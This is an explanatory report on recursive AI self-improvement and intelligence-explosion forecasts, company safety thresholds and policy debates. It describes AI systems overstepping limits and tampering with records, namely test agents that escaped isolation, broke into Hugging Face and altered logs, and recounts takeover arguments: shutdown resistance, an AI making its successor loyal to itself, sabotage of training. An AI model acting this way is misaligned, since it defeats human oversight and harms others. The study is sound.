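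AI progress has probably sped up, at least at Anthropic, and AI is probably the main cause. This is more than the doubters expected, but it doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. The condition concerns what would happen if outside inputs stayed constant, but companies kept adding training compute. OpenAI, at least, also used a rapidly growing share of its research compute to run agents. That share can't grow past 100%, so some of the recent acceleration could be temporary.

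METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who estimated the chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

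The calibration assumes that ECI points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a 1.9-fold increase in points gained per year means that the growth rate of effective compute also rose 1.9-fold. If METR's estimate is right, one leading company got much of the way to the panel's threshold of a threefold acceleration within 15 months of the forecast. Both medians now look too low, though nobody has yet measured a threefold acceleration.

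In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. Such a system could be built without a threefold acceleration if it were slow or expensive or had to wait for compute. A threefold acceleration could also come first, with people still directing the work.

The industry has since given similar or earlier dates. OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision. After METR's November assessment, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the work that Claude leads. Mowshowitz reports that, on this extrapolation, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

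Todd's extrapolation is the least reliable of these forecasts, because it assumes that a few months of rapid growth will continue through the tasks that have so far been hardest to automate. The rise from 1% to 26% may have come mostly from engineering, while the last few per cent could consist of choosing research directions. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics could delay even a feedback loop strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition.

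### What companies could publish

Companies already hold most of the data needed to replace the guesses in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that they think companies could share without revealing how their models work. The most useful would be:

- **Training compute for models released since 2024.** Outsiders could then estimate how fast efficiency is growing, which is half of the calculation of r.
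- **Research spending on people, experiments and running AI, year by year.** This would give the growth of research effort, the other half.
- **Efficiency measured at several model sizes.** This would show how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing.
- **The share of technical advances that came from AI.** OpenAI's interviews about who supplied the main ideas are a first step, but they cover few people and two models.
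- **A randomized trial of the effect of more capable models on research.** This would measure the gain per point directly.

The trial would matter most, because the gain per point is the input nobody has measured. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model 10 points weaker, which at recent rates is about eight months older. All the teams would have the same number of people, the same chips and the same goal, such as reducing the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. Comparing models as close as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would not work, because a 15% difference between teams could easily be due to luck.

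If the gain per point were at the threshold, the teams with the newer model would achieve as much as teams with the older model and 4.7 times the research effort. If the gain were 9% per point, the factor would be only 2.4. To find out how much extra effort would produce the same results, the company could give other teams the older model but two or five times the people and chips. It could also repeat the trial with each new generation of model to see whether the gain per point was rising towards the threshold.

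## How the idea has been used in arguments about AI risk

People want to know how strong the feedback loop is largely because of what a runaway loop might lead to. Since 1965, writers have used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue for building AI quickly as well as for caution.

### From docility to dominance

Good discussed both the intelligence explosion and the problem of control in a single paper. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In his argument, people would need no further inventions of their own because the first machine would set off an intelligence explosion. For the same reason, they would have to solve the problem of control with that machine. Good said little about how to do that.

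In a 1993 lecture quoted in Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He argued that confining such a mind would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times as fast as its guards has almost two years to think during each of their minutes. He also expected bans to fail, because they would only ensure that someone else built the technology first.

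Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and in a 2001 text that Thorstad quotes, he called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later came to worry that a superintelligent machine could destroy what people value without being hostile. For instance, a machine built to make paperclips might take people apart for their atoms.

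The institute therefore called for research on "Friendly AI". It reasoned that a machine with good values would not want to change them, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that turned him into a killer, so the values would survive every round of self-improvement. It argued that safety work has to come before an intelligence explosion, because nobody could correct the machine once it was improving faster than people could follow.

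In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the intelligence explosion to argue that a machine would be able to take over. He argued that in a takeoff lasting months or less, a single project would probably gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate the world. He also argued that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), and that most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off (the instrumental convergence thesis). Together, the three claims imply that humanity could lose everything unless people take serious precautions.

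Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to rivalry between states in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He inferred that even a modest lead over China could decide a war. He therefore argued that American laboratories should guard their secrets far more closely, and that the US government would eventually take charge of AI development.

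*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), uses an intelligence explosion to show how people could lose control of AI before the public knew. In the scenario, a company lets its AI systems do its research, and one of those systems designs its successor to be loyal to it rather than to the company. As Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out, a key premise is that the most powerful models stay hidden inside companies. A scenario like this can show how the steps might fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

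### Which dangers need an explosion

Ord lists several reasons why self-improvement might be dangerous. None of them requires singular growth, and one doesn't even require progress to speed up.

**Less time to correct mistakes.** Even a one-time speed-up leaves people less time to correct mistakes if it speeds up threats more than remedies. Suppose a new threat appears every year and takes nine months to counter, so people deal with each one before the next arrives. If threats appear ten times as often but still take nine months to counter, seven more arrive before people have dealt with the first.

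If AI speeds up threats and remedies equally, defenders can keep pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think this is possible in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. They are more worried about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient.

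Faster progress could make the jumps in capability between successive models larger. Society could learn from the harm that moderately capable AI does, but not if a jump skips that stage. The size of a jump is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between releases. Epoch AI estimates that the field gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so models released three months apart would differ by 3.5 points. If progress became four times as fast, they would differ by 14 points, but monthly releases would reduce this to less than 5.

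Jumps between model releases get larger only if progress speeds up more than releases do. Even singular growth may not produce larger jumps, because it can consist of small steps that come faster and faster. But a company that keeps its models secret for a year can surprise everyone else even if progress is steady.

An AI that helps to build its successor could pass on its own flaws or deliberately corrupt the successor's training. This risk arises only if people don't properly check the AI's work, which could happen even in a laboratory where progress was steady or slowing. Accelerating progress would increase the risk by leaving less time to inspect each generation.

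People can also lose control of AI systems without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI tested the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 internal agents. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

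The danger that a small lead turns into dominance depends most on acceleration, because the proportional gap has to widen. If two developers follow the same curve in the earlier table of growth, six months apart, the leader on the exponential curve is always about 5% ahead. On the hyperbolic curve, the lead grows from 5% in year 1 to 50% in year 10, and after 10.9 years the leader has six times the follower's level. The gap would also widen without limit under double exponential growth, so this danger doesn't require a singularity.

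The follower must also be unable to catch up by copying, and the leader's extra ability must bring real power. For example, Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. They add that rivals who feared this might attack first. Governments need only believe an explosion is coming for this danger to arise, so exaggerated claims about one could do harm.

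### Problems besides AI takeover

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that society would face many hard-to-reverse decisions one after another. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on whether developers can align it, meaning make it pursue what people want.

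Some of these problems would arise even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Whoever controlled superintelligence could use it to seize power. New weapons might include engineered diseases and swarms of drones. Governments would have to decide what rights digital beings should have, if any, and who may claim resources in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all such problems to a superintelligence they trust, because some of the problems will arise before such a system exists and some opportunities to solve them will close early. For example, it may be easier to agree on how to share the resources of space before anyone knows who will be able to reach them.

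Their argument requires AI with broad capabilities, though not singular growth. If AI advanced rapidly only in mathematics and programming, it would not produce a century of progress in weapons and medicine within a few years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

### Thresholds in company policies

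In its first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI warned that a model able to improve itself could lead to new capabilities too fast for people to anticipate or react to, according to Transformer. The leading AI companies now have policies that define how much AI may contribute to AI research before stricter safeguards apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

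Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if two years of AI progress happen in one, plausibly because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, training becomes 9 times as powerful in a normal year and 81 times as powerful in a year at double the pace.

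METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before. This is very close to that threshold, and the estimate's margin of error extends well past it. The same pace would be far below OpenAI's Critical level, so the two companies differ greatly in how much acceleration they treat as an emergency.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work. It expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. A separate threshold makes sense because such sabotage doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses.

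By contrast, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework merged the risks from automated research with those from misaligned AI, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) had already extended its safety reviews for models with advanced research abilities to large-scale use inside the company. This matters because such models could do most of their work and damage before the public can use them.

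It is less clear what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has said that it cannot commit to its strictest recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The reasoning is plausible, but any company in a race could use it, which is a good argument for rules that bind all of them.

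Companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside group evaluated for GPT-5.5. METR's later work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine such claims, but also that much of the evidence may remain secret.

### Calls for public rules

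In September 2026, OpenAI said the law should require it and other companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

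Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, is more alarmed. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards for continued development. But he also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he sees no other way for it to stay at the frontier.

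Pachocki also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared later that month. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, so their argument doesn't depend on a singularity.

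They argue that an explosion driven by software alone is possible and that society isn't ready for it. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimate that r, the return to research, is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

They acknowledge that the evidence on whether compute would hold progress back is mixed, and that they found no direct evidence on how much progress would be slowed by long training runs. Several authors, including Davidson, Eth and Korinek, also developed the growth models that the argument relies on. The paper therefore shows that prominent people in industry and academia take the possibility seriously, but adds little independent evidence that an explosion would happen.

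Chan and colleagues make three main recommendations:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.
- **Be able to slow it down.** Governments could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, prepare ways to pause particular research and develop methods to check that other countries keep their agreements.
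- **Prepare for the effects.** Governments would draw up emergency plans, strengthen defences against biological attacks and make sure that their own use of AI stays within the law.

The second recommendation carries the most risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Pausing particular work may also achieve less than it seems. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August because the model might be capable of hacking, the computing used for one kind of training on such models fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

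Some scientists in China share the concern. Transformer lists the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, along with Bengio and Hinton, among the researchers who have warned that AI able to copy and improve itself could threaten human existence. An international group of scientists that met in Beijing in 2024 declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The declaration is not government policy, but it weakens the argument that talks with China would be pointless because nobody there takes the risk seriously.

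### What AI researchers think

Public warnings come from people who chose to speak out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That share is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already cared about self-improvement were therefore much more likely to be included. The interviews are more useful as a record of the reasons participants gave.

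Most participants expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognize such ideas in advance.

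Company researchers and academics explained their disagreement differently. The company researchers said they had watched progress overturn one sceptical argument after another, while the academics said that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. But academics also face pressure. One participant said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being taken for a crackpot. Because both groups have reasons to favour their own view, their confidence is not a good substitute for measurements.

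The participants also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Almost all favoured more transparency. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

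### Criticism of the idea's influence

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis has had more influence than its evidence justifies. He says it helped shift donations from global health and development to preventing AI catastrophes, especially within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The hypothesis also makes some policies look more urgent, such as a windfall clause, under which AI companies would agree in advance to share extreme profits.

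He acknowledges that some arguments for catastrophic risk don't rely on an explosion, but he thinks they face three extra difficulties. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete and society has time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system could take over. If AI is less powerful, it may not be able to destroy humanity. And if the danger is far off, today's safety research may not apply to future AI, and later generations may be better placed to act.

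The last difficulty has become much less serious since he wrote. AI agents already do a large part of AI research, and safety work on current models concerns systems that companies use every day. The first two difficulties remain, because leads between companies have been short and a system that can break into computers is still far from being able to end human civilization.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly however quickly the technology improves. They want governments to make society more resilient and to avoid drastic measures against superintelligence, because those measures could concentrate power in a few hands. Narayanan also argues, according to Transformer, that AI's need for real-world data will limit how fast it advances.

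Their argument is strong for risks that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment. It is weaker for dangers inside AI companies, which adopt new models almost at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before ordinary customers could use them.

Other critics suspect that talk of self-improvement is good for business. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, the company's older slogan for its goal. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made their recent statements while preparing to sell shares to the public. Such statements could attract investors by suggesting that the company may soon own a runaway technology.

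Some also doubt that the companies want the rules they ask for. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lehane wrote the same day that OpenAI had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Lawmakers can test such claims by comparing the amendments a company proposes with its public statements.

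The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false. METR, for instance, found more acceleration at Anthropic than the company had reported. Some warnings also come from outside the companies. Hinton left Google and has warned about AI for years.

Another, older complaint is that talk of dramatic futures distracts people from present problems. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that regretted a tendency to dwell on "radical long-term outcomes". He suggests paying more attention to biased systems, opaque decisions and disruption to jobs. Horvitz, who co-wrote the account of that panel, is now among those warning of an intelligence explosion.

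The complaint that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms is reasonable about budgets, since money spent on one problem can't also go to another. It has less support when applied to public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about present harms.

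The best reply to the critics is that preparation can be worthwhile even if an explosion is unlikely. A measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of an explosion multiplied by the harm the measure would then prevent. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a measure would prevent $100 billion of harm if an explosion happened. A reporting system might cost $100 million, which would be worthwhile if the probability were above 0.1%, while a long pause in training might cost $50 billion, which would require a probability above 50%.

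This supports watching for early signs of an explosion and putting safeguards in place before AI takes over the research, as Eth and Davidson propose in Forethought's work on software progress. Reporting and incident rules would be useful even if progress turned out to be slow. The same reasoning doesn't justify expensive measures unless there is better evidence that an explosion is likely or that the measures would work. Calling the possible harm infinite doesn't justify them either, since that argument would justify any cost, however small the chance of harm.
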